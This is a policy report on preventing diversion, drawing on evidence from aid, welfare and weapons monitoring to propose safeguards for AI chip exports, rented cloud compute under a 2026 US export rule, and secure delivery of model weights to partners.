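Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken chose 283 villages by lottery, and officials there learned before construction began that the auditors would definitely come. In a separate lottery, he chose about two-thirds of all the villages for more scrutiny by residents. Each of these villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the team accounted for the money, and half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms.

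Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what the road had cost, then compared that estimate with the village's own accounts to measure what was missing. Some sand always blows off the truck, so the team built four test roads to measure normal losses.

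In villages that expected only the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were sure they would be audited. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 depending on the method, and the lowest could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit. Losses in villages audited both during and after construction were not significantly different from losses in villages audited only afterwards.

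Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings to a public meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that audits cut the missing share to about 6%. Audited projects also hired more relatives of the people in charge, and the auditors did not check for this.

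The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% but hardly changed total losses. They reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials, and materials accounted for most of the spending. Villagers seem to have known at least as much about the materials as about the wages. Olken's explanation is that a worker who complained about missing wages might get the money back, whereas a better road would benefit everyone, so each villager could leave it to someone else to complain about missing materials.

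Audits may also discourage residents from keeping watch themselves. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on the same experiment, finds that community participation did reduce losses in villages without a promised audit, but not in villages with one.

### Publishing what schools are owed

In the 1990s Uganda's government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil, to cover costs other than wages. The money went through district officials. Reinikka and Svensson, in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, compared the finance ministry's payment records with what the schools received. In 1995 the average school received 24% of its grant, and more than half received nothing.

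The government then began publishing its monthly transfers to each district in newspapers, so that schools and parents could ask officials where the money was. By 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant.

Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet to separate the effect of the newspapers from other changes. Head teachers near an outlet knew more about the grant rules and payment dates, and the share of grant money their schools received rose more. Schools with better access to newspapers had no such advantage before the campaign, which supports the view that information made a difference.

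The size of that difference is disputed. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, points out that in the same years Uganda's government also began paying each grant into its own bank account instead of sending districts a lump sum, abolished school fees and accepted donors' conditions on monitoring. Schools with newspapers improved by 13.8 percentage points more than schools without them, while the average improvement was 58 points. The 13.8 points may understate the campaign's effect, since radio also carried the information and district officials could not always tell which schools had read the newspaper. Reinikka and Svensson once credited the campaign with nearly 75% of the improvement, but Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that figure.

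The improvement also looks smaller when measured by the amount of money lost rather than the share. Enrolment and the grant per pupil both roughly doubled, so the total grant grew from about 8 billion to 39 billion shillings. A 78% loss on the first sum is about 6 billion shillings, and an 18% loss on the second is about 7 billion. Hubbard calculates that the amount diverted fell by only 12% after adjusting for inflation.

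A later replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirms that the campaign reduced diversion but does not support the original finding that pupils also learned more.

### Identity checks and stock reconciliation

The Indian state of Jharkhand supplies subsidised food through local ration shops. A shopkeeper can sell some of the grain on the open market and record it as distributed rations. To prevent this, the state began requiring customers to prove who they were through Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, usually with a fingerprint.

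*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on fingerprint checks at Indian ration shops, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The checks alone did not measurably reduce theft. A fingerprint shows that the right customer came to the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the checks began received about 10% less food.

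In 2017 the state added reconciliation. It compared the grain it had sent to each shop with the sales recorded on the shop's electronic machine, then reduced the next delivery by the amount that should have been left over. Theft fell, but customers also received less food. Shopkeepers had already sold or lost some of the grain that should have been left over, so they did not have enough for their customers when the smaller deliveries arrived. The state soon dropped the policy.

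Economists disagree about what this episode shows. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, argue that such a short-lived policy does not change their verdict of "pain without gain". In a response with the same main title, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defend their finding that reconciliation reduced theft but increased hardship.

Between 1.5 million and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. From 2016 to 2018 the state also cancelled ration cards it believed belonged to households that did not exist. According to The Wire, a survey found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. In later advice on biometric checks, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a fallback that works offline.

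### Stopping food aid to Ethiopia

In early 2023, aid workers found donated food on sale in markets in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia that was recovering from a civil war. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and the US aid agency USAID stopped food deliveries to Tigray that spring. In June they extended the halt to the whole country, where about 20 million people needed help. USAID called the diversion widespread and coordinated. Donors suspected federal and regional officials, but the Ethiopian government objected to taking most of the blame.

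Local officials had helped choose who received food and had controlled much of its storage and distribution. Someone who controls both the recipient list and the warehouse can invent recipients and record their food as delivered.

Before resuming deliveries in Ethiopia, WFP took more control over who received food and registered recipients digitally. It also marked food bags, tracked stocks more closely, trained distributors and strengthened its complaint hotlines. Deliveries restarted in stages from August 2023 and resumed nationwide that December. WFP introduced these measures together and without a comparison group, so it is hard to tell which reduced diversion. The suspension gave WFP and USAID leverage to demand changes, but it also deprived people who had not stolen any food of aid for months. WFP later tightened its controls in about 30 other countries it considered high-risk.

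### Tracking cargo into Gaza

The UN 2720 mechanism, named after a Security Council resolution of December 2023, tracks aid that the UN and its partners send to Gaza. It records when cargo reaches a crossing, when trucks collect it and whether it arrives at its destination. Its monitors check collection and delivery where they are allowed to go (UN2720 Mechanism, 2025).

According to the UN2720 Mechanism's *Monthly Overview* (2025), trucks collected about 24,800 tonnes from the crossings in September 2025, and just over 8,200 tonnes, about a third, reached the intended civilian destination that month. Some of the rest may have been in storage or on the road at month's end, so the gap does not measure diversion exactly.

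The UN also counts interceptions directly. A UN spokesman quoted by CGTN (2025) said that about 80% of collected supplies were intercepted between 19 May and 9 October 2025, compared with 5% between 10 and 28 October, after a ceasefire began.

"Intercepted" means that cargo was taken before it reached its destination, regardless of who took it or what happened to it afterwards. JNS's *UN confirms 88% of aid trucks in Gaza looted before reaching destination* reports an earlier UN count that combined trucks stopped peacefully by crowds with trucks stopped by armed groups. Flour counts as diverted whether a hungry family ate it or a gang sold it, but it is evidence of a trade in stolen aid only if it was sold.

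The UN2720 Mechanism notes that the percentages also cover only aid that went through it. The Jerusalem Post's *UN underreported aid delivered to Gaza by 6,000 trucks since May alone* criticises the UN's public dashboard for leaving out aid from governments, private companies and other suppliers. The interception rate for UN cargo therefore cannot be applied to all the food entering Gaza.

Radio Algérie's *Zionist Restrictions Continue to Hinder Delivery of Essential Supplies to Gaza* (2026) quotes UN data showing deliveries of fewer than 42,000 pallets of aid in June 2026, down from about 46,600 in May. The UN spokesman blamed closed crossings and restrictions on supplies. A fall for those reasons does not indicate that diversion rose.

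### Counting weapons in Ukraine and Israel

The US Department of Defense (DoD) applies "enhanced end-use monitoring" to some exported military equipment because it contains sensitive technology or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. This equipment includes Javelin and Stinger missiles and some night-vision devices. DoD staff are supposed to count these items by serial number within 90 days of arrival and then every year.

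The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has examined how well this works in wartime:

| Country and date | Overdue | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, June 2023 | 59% by value ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion) | Few staff, limits on movement, no wartime procedures until December 2022, poor database controls |
| Ukraine, May 2024 | 12% of items, worth about $200 million | Incomplete records, especially for weapons delivered in 2022 |
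| Israel, November 2024 | 56% of items available for inspection | Wartime conditions, travel restrictions, staff shortages |

The 2023 figure comes from the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). It measures how many checks were late. The evaluation did not count missing weapons or assess whether anyone had diverted weapons.

Ukraine's improvement by 2024 came partly from a change in record-keeping. DoD had begun accepting inventories from Ukraine's own forces, which sent quarterly reports by serial number. When those forces reported a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, US staff took it off the overdue list. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) concludes that soldiers had probably fired many of the missiles that nobody ever counted.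 That is plausible in a war, but the missing records make it hard to confirm. Ukrainian forces also later found 421 items in stock that they had wrongly reported as lost, destroyed or used.

Weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine were harder to track. The US database had no inventory data for 30% of them. The State Department approved these transfers, but it had no agreement with the Defense Department on who would notify the US offices responsible for counting the weapons, so some of those offices never learned that a shipment had left the donor country for Ukraine.

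The DoD Inspector General published a partly redacted *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* in December 2025. Dayton Daily News reports that only 44% of the items available for inspection had up-to-date checks in November 2024, down from 69% before the war. Checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days late. The US office in Israel had also failed to keep accurate records of items that Israeli forces had deployed or used.

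The Jerusalem Post adds that State Department travel restrictions contributed to the delays and that the two bodies supervising the office did not notice the problem. It also reports that, according to the audit, incomplete monitoring does not imply misuse.

The inspector general found tracking failures in parts of the $13.4 billion in military aid that the US sent to Israel after October 2023. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) has a headline that could mislead readers into thinking the failures covered the full amount. The public version of the audit does not identify which types of weapons were overdue.

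Even when staff notice a problem, they may not know whether to report it. DoD staff abroad told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they used "professional judgment" to decide what to report to the State Department (The Intercept, 2025).

### What carries over to chips

Audits should work against chip diversion if BIS tells every operator that it will be inspected within the year, but not when. Inspectors would also need evidence that supports a penalty. Missing receipts led to few punishments in Indonesia, but operators would find it harder to explain away missing chips identified by serial number.

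The hiring of relatives suggests another risk. Stricter counts of chips might lead dishonest operators to rent computing power to prohibited customers instead.

Identity checks need to be combined with reconciliation, because attestation, like a ration customer's fingerprint, does not show what is missing. A supplier could also copy Jharkhand's deduction, so that a distributor that couldn't account for 60 servers would receive 60 fewer in its next shipment. This would penalize the distributor for losses without waiting for a criminal case.

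The supplier should start with a physical count, so that old bookkeeping errors do not reduce new deliveries. It should also let the distributor contest the result, because reduced deliveries would hurt the distributor's honest customers. Jharkhand's cancelled ration cards show the risk of automatically blacklisting every operator whose chips do not respond. A wrongly blocked cloud company would suffer less than a family without food, so somewhat stricter rules are easier to justify for chips.

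Suspending deliveries is less harmful for chips than for food. The supplier loses sales and customers wait longer, but few people would be in immediate danger. Those lost sales are a reason to let someone other than the supplier decide whether to suspend deliveries. WFP's reforms in Ethiopia also support separating the people who approve recipients from those who handle the goods and confirm delivery. In the Taiwanese case, sales staff allegedly helped a buyer pass the inspection meant to detect diversion.

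**Tracking** narrows down where a loss happened, but may do little to prevent it. Interceptions of aid in Gaza fell from 80% to 5% after the ceasefire, but the UN tracked cargo both before and after it, so the truce and the greater flow of aid are more likely explanations than the tracking. Discovering a loss late is still more useful for chips than for flour, because people soon eat the flour.

**End-use monitoring** carries over most directly to AI chips, including its weaknesses. BIS should report overdue checks separately from missing chips, because a shortage of inspectors can make checks overdue even when no chips have been diverted. It should also be wary of write-offs. A failed GPU still exists, unlike a fired missile, so BIS could require the operator to keep it for inspection before removing it from the inventory. When chips move between approved countries, the officials responsible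 for both sites need to be told, or each office may assume that the other is counting them.

**Complaints from recipients** are the safeguard least applicable to chip diversion. Ugandan head teachers and Indonesian workers had lost money and could get it back by complaining. Medicine serialisation has a similar advantage, because pharmacies do not want to buy fake pills. In chip diversion, however, the seller, intermediary and buyer may all profit. The buyer already knows what it was supposed to receive and has no reason to report that the chips arrived. Publishing its order would help only if a competitor, an employee or someone at a nearby data centre noticed a problem.

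### Public and donated computing time

Recipients' complaints could be much more useful when a government or company donates computing time for research. Suppose a foundation gives a university a million GPU-hours for ten research groups, 100,000 hours each. The university's computing centre lets each group use 60,000 hours and sells the other 400,000 to a startup. The foundation sees that a million hours were used and thinks they all went to research. A research group can't know that 40,000 of its hours are missing unless it was told the size of its award.

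The foundation could prevent this by telling each group directly what it is owed and publishing the full list. The notice should state the number of hours, the dates and the chip model, because an hour on an old GPU is worth less than an hour on a new one. Each group could then compare its award with a monthly statement of what it used.

Groups also need a way to complain that does not go through the computing centre, because a student who depends on the centre for computing time may be reluctant to accuse it openly. In Indonesia, the anonymous comment forms reduced losses only when they were handed out by schools rather than by village officials, who could give them to their supporters.

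Complaints will not reveal every diversion. A group that needs only 60,000 hours may never notice that it was owed 100,000. A group that sublets its allocation will stay silent, as the buyer of smuggled chips does. The foundation would still have to compare the usage logs of randomly chosen projects with the approved research. A public list could also help, because rejected applicants would have a reason to report a winner that was selling its hours.

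## Tracking who uses rented compute

Commercial customers, like research groups, can resell computing time without moving any chips. NVIDIA's staff could not have learned whose programs were running at Megaspeed by counting the GPUs there.

### How compute reaches an unapproved user

Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia has a licence for 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to an animation company in Singapore. The company needs only 100 and sublets the other 700 to a firm in Shenzhen. The operator sees one paying customer using what it rented. The operator might have discovered the sublet by asking why an animation company needs 800 H100s.

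The animation company might also be a shell that the Shenzhen firm set up to open the account. Its registration papers could be genuine, so the data centre would have to trace its owners.

Cloud resellers make the end user harder to identify. A reseller rents capacity in bulk and sells it in smaller amounts, sometimes to another reseller. Each company in the chain may know only its own customer. The data centre can learn who the end user is only if its contract requires every reseller to pass the name back.

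Cloud companies also sell or give away credits, which are prepaid balances that customers spend on computing time. A startup with $100,000 in credits might need only half and sell the rest by letting someone else use its account. The balance falls as it would in normal use, and the cloud company has no new customer to check.

### The data-centre end-use control

The November 2026 rule deals with rentals in section 744.24 of the EAR, which restricts the supply of chips used to provide them. This restriction is separate from the licence requirements for particular destinations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' TPP ratings) to restricted companies. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or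 its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

The control applies worldwide except in the United States. According to National Law Review, chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents them there is not covered. US cloud companies' foreign data centres are not exempt, according to WilmerHale.

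BIS treats a change in how chips are used as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. An operator that installed 2,000 H100s for local customers would therefore need a licence before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company. Whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing and keep a record of the warning.

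Data centres count as one if their network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single pool. An operator running 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta for a Chinese customer would therefore count all 800 together if the two sites were linked this way.

According to Holland & Knight, the control also covers **indirect access**, in which a tenant from an unrestricted country trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. Read literally, the control could apply to a French laboratory that rents GPUs in Malaysia and supplies a finished model to a bank in Shanghai.

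Lawyers disagree about what happens when a data centre withholds customer information, and each side is partly right. The rule calls withholding it a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a prohibited use, but the seller can still go ahead if it first resolves the red flag, for example by getting reliable ownership records from another source.

Operators that already served restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says that filing an application is not enough. An operator that continues without a licence may face restrictions on future exports. The transition rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing power it refers to, though WilmerHale thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)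 probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS guidance from May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) was more lenient and did not require bona fide operators to stop using chips they had already installed.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The supplier must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because it states that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

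The exemption would also be hard to police. A GPU that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night. An auditor could not tell the difference from chip counts or bills and would need records of which programs ran.

### An older rule with a 50% test

A small data centre can still fall under the October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this rule always covered chips in another country if a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of the data centre's computing power remotely.

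For example, a data centre with 500 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 million, well below the new threshold. If a Chinese company rents 300 of them, it uses 60% of the capacity. Under BIS's interpretation, the exporter needed a licence if it knew of the arrangement.

BIS has asked companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls this position retroactive. An operator that relied in 2024 on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services has a reasonable complaint, although that advice covered the service and not the export of the chips used to provide it.

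### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, which means that the 758th H100 crosses the threshold. National Law Review's figures for other hardware are:

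| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about 1.2 megawatts, including cooling.

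Suppose four Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s in the same data centre. Each has access to 200 × 15,832 = 3,166,400 TPP, about a quarter of the threshold. Together they have 12,665,600 TPP, which is over it.

It is unclear whether the operator needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether separate customers are added together. WilmerHale describes the limit as a total for all the restricted companies a data centre serves, whereas Katten describes it as applying to "a" company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation uses both the singular and the plural.

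Counting the tenants' chips together is the safer reading, and probably the intended one. If each company had its own allowance, one data centre could rent 750 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, 7,500 in all, without a licence. Even under that reading, an operator should check whether the four tenants have the same parent. Katten recommends tracking the total for each customer group across linked sites.

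### Auditing what a provider supplied

Avellar and Grunewald propose a "compute provisioning audit" to find out how much computing each customer received. They wrote it with possible future limits in mind, since cloud access was largely unregulated when they did their research. The procedure has four steps:

1. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs, which record the chips each customer had and when, along with bills and any data on utilisation or power.
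2. It calculates the number of arithmetic operations that each customer's chips performed.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares them with the hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The calculation in step 2 is:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's programs achieve. A provider that has not measured utilisation can assume a standard value or estimate the amount of computation from power consumption.

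Take a customer that pays for 512 H100s for a 90-day quarter, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, its operations should come to:

989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 512 ≈ 1.58 × 10²⁴

But the allocation logs show that the customer had 800 H100s throughout:

| Record | H100s | GPU-hours | Operations | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 512 | 1,105,920 | 1.58 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 million |
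| Allocation logs | 800 | 1,728,000 | 2.46 × 10²⁴ | 12.7 million |
| Difference | 288 | 622,080 | 0.89 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 million |

If the customer is a restricted company, the bills put it below the threshold and the logs put it above.

Electricity use can show whether the bill or the logs have the right number of servers. If the eight-GPU servers average 70% of their maximum 10.2 kilowatts, or 7.14 kilowatts each, the 64 servers on the bill would use about 987 megawatt-hours in the quarter, and the 100 servers in the logs would use about 1,542. A meter reading near 1,542 megawatt-hours would mean that the extra 36 servers were running.

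The difference could still have an innocent explanation. The provider may have given the customer free hours after an outage, or billed some of the time the following quarter. The auditor should ask for the credit note or the later invoice. If neither exists, an employee may be selling capacity off the books.

Many companies reserve spare capacity, so it is normal for a customer to pay for more computing than it uses. But if a customer pays for 800 GPUs and the meter shows almost no power use, an inspector should check that the GPUs are still in the building.

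The proposal's main weakness is that the provider carries out every step, so a dishonest provider could alter the logs and bills to match. An independent auditor should therefore copy the logs directly from the system that assigns the chips and get the electricity readings from the landlord or power company.

The audit also needs to change because the November rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not the work it does over a quarter. A customer with 200 H100s for two months and 800 in the third averages 400, or about 6.3 million TPP, but has 12.7 million in the third month. A report of the quarter's total would not show that peak, so the provider should also report each customer's highest daily allocation.

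### Checking the customer behind the account

Logs record which account used the chips, but a Singapore animation company's account looks the same whether its own staff or a firm in Shenzhen runs the programs, so the cloud provider also has to investigate the customer.

Katten advises operators to screen customers and their beneficial owners, and to have each customer state how it will use the computing power, including any model training. Contracts should ban use by restricted companies and resale to them, and let the operator audit, suspend or drop a customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may have to amend older contracts, which may lack these terms, and that their customers may need to amend contracts further down the chain.

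Avellar and Grunewald also propose that an auditor compare the customer's declared use with business registries and financial statements. They rate this check as weak because a front company can choose a line of business that explains heavy computing use. The check is more likely to catch a careless subletter, such as the animation company, than a well-prepared front company.

With a reseller, the operator has two reasonable choices. It can require the names and owners of all large end users, or it can cap the reseller's total compute below the threshold, so that the reseller's share alone would not exceed it even if every user were a restricted company. The cap lets the reseller keep its customer list private, but the operator would still have to count the capped amount towards its own total.

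Credits need similar terms. The provider can tie them to a verified company and forbid transfers. If the people logging in or the type of work suddenly changes, the provider should ask why before it closes the account, because the customer could have changed its staff or product.

A public computing programme can compare usage logs with the approved research and give each named researcher a separate login. It could also let groups exchange unused hours for time in a later round, since they are more tempted to sell hours that expire at the end of the year.

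### Can BIS enforce this abroad?

BIS's legal authority to control remote access is open to dispute. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control cloud access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Treating a change of use as a transfer of the chips helps the agency's case, because BIS already has the power to regulate transfers.

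Even if the rule is lawful, BIS cannot freely inspect the logs of a data centre in Jakarta. It can, however, fine foreign companies that do business in the United States. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sales of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. But Bosch had reported itself, so the case is poor evidence that BIS can find violations that a foreign company conceals.

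BIS has more influence over operators that want to keep buying American chips. It can put an operator on the Entity List or tell its suppliers in writing that they need a licence. The next supplier must also ask about the operator's customers. None of this would deter a company that planned to rent out its existing chips for a few years and then close.

### Privacy, lost business and split use

A record of how many GPUs each customer rents can reveal that a company is about to train a large model, so customers have good reason to keep it from competitors. Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting them to heavy users in high-risk countries. Auditors do not need to read a customer's data or programs. To protect customers further, an independent auditor could check the full records and send BIS only the cases above the threshold. Checking claims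 to the recommender exemption is more intrusive, because it is hard to test what the chips are doing without examining the customer's workload.

Some operators in Southeast Asia will lose business, because their Chinese customers may move to providers that use non-American chips. BIS will consider licences case by case, so large rentals to Chinese companies are not banned outright. But an operator that misses the February deadline may have to cut off a major tenant. Katten expects less disruption for data centres in places such as Europe that serve ordinary customers. Some Chinese demand might also move to data centres in the United States, where American authorities can get the records more easily.

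A customer can also spread its work across several providers. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, it has 2,800, or about 44 million TPP. Each provider supplies only 11.1 million TPP and may see nothing wrong. The rule on linked data centres would help only if the sites worked as a single pool.

Training one large model across four separate data centres is slow and difficult because the chips constantly exchange data. But a company can easily divide smaller experiments, or the work of running a finished model for its users. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons research, may not need much computing power. They note that a separate BIS policy may require Americans to get a licence before knowingly helping to train models for such purposes on behalf of companies from embargoed countries.

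Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud providers share information to catch split use, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers would be reluctant to show their customer lists to competitors, so BIS or an independent body could receive the lists and add up the compute rented by each ultimate parent. In the example, the recipient would find one company with 2,800 H100s. But if the company had used a different shell at each provider and no provider had traced the owner, the recipient would find four customers with 700 each.

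## Delivering model weights through a third party

A cloud company that rents out chips still has them when the rental ends, but a laboratory that gives a partner its model weights can't be sure of getting them back, because the partner may have kept a copy. The size of this risk depends on how the laboratory lets other people use the model.

### Four ways to provide a model

| Method | Where the file is | Who could copy it | What the laboratory can do about misuse |
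|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet only | On machines the laboratory owns or rents | Its own staff, and perhaps the company it rents from | Close the customer's account |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | In the partner's data centres | The partner's administrators, unless the hardware keeps them out | End the contract and stop releasing decryption keys |
| Installation on a customer's machines | In the customer's building | The customer's administrators, with the same exception | Stop releasing keys, or sue if the file was never encrypted |
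| Open release | Everywhere | Anyone | Very little |

A customer who uses a model over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never receives the weights. The customer could train another model to imitate those answers, but that model would have different weights. But many laboratories rent some of their machines, so even providing access over the internet can put the weights on another company's hardware.

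Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two kinds of cloud hosting. An AI laboratory can rent machines and build its own service on them, or the cloud company can run the model and sell access itself, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. In the second case, the cloud company usually has the customer records, so the laboratory depends on it to find out who is using the model.

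Some customers want the weights on their own machines because their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. Others want a copy nearby to shorten the delay before each answer. In both cases, a computer outside the laboratory needs the weights in readable form, because calculating with encrypted numbers is still too slow for large models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which a machine decrypts the weights only inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read.

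### Signing the files

The recipient first needs to know that it has the right files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a free tool for checking this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and OpenSSF (2025) published a specification in June. Contributors include Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft.

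The tool computes a hash of each file and lists it in a manifest with the file's name and location, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The laboratory signs the manifest, and the recipient checks the signature and the hashes. Because each file has its own hash, if one file in a 200-file model has changed, the recipient can identify it and request only that file again.

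OpenSSF considers signing models important because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that puts it into service. In October 2025, Sigstore still listed the development status of its signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as "Alpha".

Signing model weights does not prevent diversion, because a stolen copy passes the same check as the original. Signing also covers only the stored files, not the model's outputs, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the body that writes internet standards. A partner could therefore hold a correctly signed copy of the best model while serving customers a cheaper one.

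### From encrypted files to a running model

Suppose a laboratory in California delivers a model to a cloud partner in Singapore. With signing added, the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic works like this:

1. The laboratory hashes and signs the files, then encrypts them with a data key. It encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key server.
2. The laboratory sends the encrypted files to the partner's ordinary storage, along with the encrypted data key. The partner can store and move the files but can't read them.
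3. The partner's machine starts the approved program inside a protected area. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The machine sends the key server an attestation, which contains hashes of the program and the temporary public key.
5. The key server checks that the attestation came from genuine hardware and that the hashes match an approved program.
6. If both checks succeed, the key server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it. The partner's network carries this message, but only the program in the protected area can open it.
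7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, compares them with the signed manifest and starts the model.
8. The key server logs the release. When the laboratory retires a machine or a version of the program, it removes that machine or version from the approved list.

If the partner ran its own program, the hashes in step 5 would not match and the machine would never get the data key. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the protected area and blocks even the operating system from reading that area's memory.

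The laboratory can compare the log with the number of keys it expects the key server to release. If the partner has 20 approved machines and each restarts once a week, the server should release about 20 keys a week. If it releases 23, the laboratory should ask about the extra three. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

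The log records only when machines load the model, not who uses it afterwards. To learn who used it, the laboratory needs the partner's customer records or a second log, which the program in the protected area could sign.

Revocation is also limited, because a machine that has already loaded the weights can keep running them until it restarts. A laboratory could shorten this period by writing the program to request permission every day and shut down without it. Old versions of the program also need to be revoked promptly. If the key server still approves a version with a known security flaw, someone could load that version to exploit the flaw.

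Even an encrypted copy of the weights is worth protecting, because a thief could keep it for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. If each partner's copy had a separate key, a leaked key would expose only that partner's copy.

### Where to keep the key

The laboratory has three choices for the key server, each with a different weakness:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
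|---|---|---|
| The cloud partner's own key service | Easy to set up, with built-in support for attestation | The partner, or someone who takes over the laboratory's account there, could change the rules for releasing keys |
| A machine that the laboratory controls | The partner can't change the rules | The laboratory has to build it securely and connect it to the partner over an outside network |
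| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, particularly if the protected area has no permanent storage |

Using the partner's key service is a poor way to prevent the partner from diverting the weights. The partner would have both the encrypted file and the system that decides who may decrypt it, so the laboratory would be relying on the partner's promise not to use one to decrypt the other. A laboratory that doesn't trust the partner with the weights should run the key server itself or put it inside the protected area.

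Some cloud companies make formal promises about access to customers' data. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines, so that its own operators have no access to this data, and its service terms include that guarantee. Such claims are hard for outsiders to check, though the security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's in 2023.

### Weak points in confidential computing

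The protected area has to include the GPUs as well as the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 has built-in support for this and can receive encrypted data, decrypt it in its own memory and attest to what it is running. A server can instead link an ordinary GPU to a protected area on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because data travels between the two unencrypted.

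Large models add a further difficulty because they don't fit on one GPU. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 GPUs spread over two eight-GPU servers. Those GPUs constantly exchange data, and the paper doesn't cover the security of the links between them. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell chips protect data on the fast links between GPUs. A laboratory whose partner uses older chips would need to ask how the partner protects those links.

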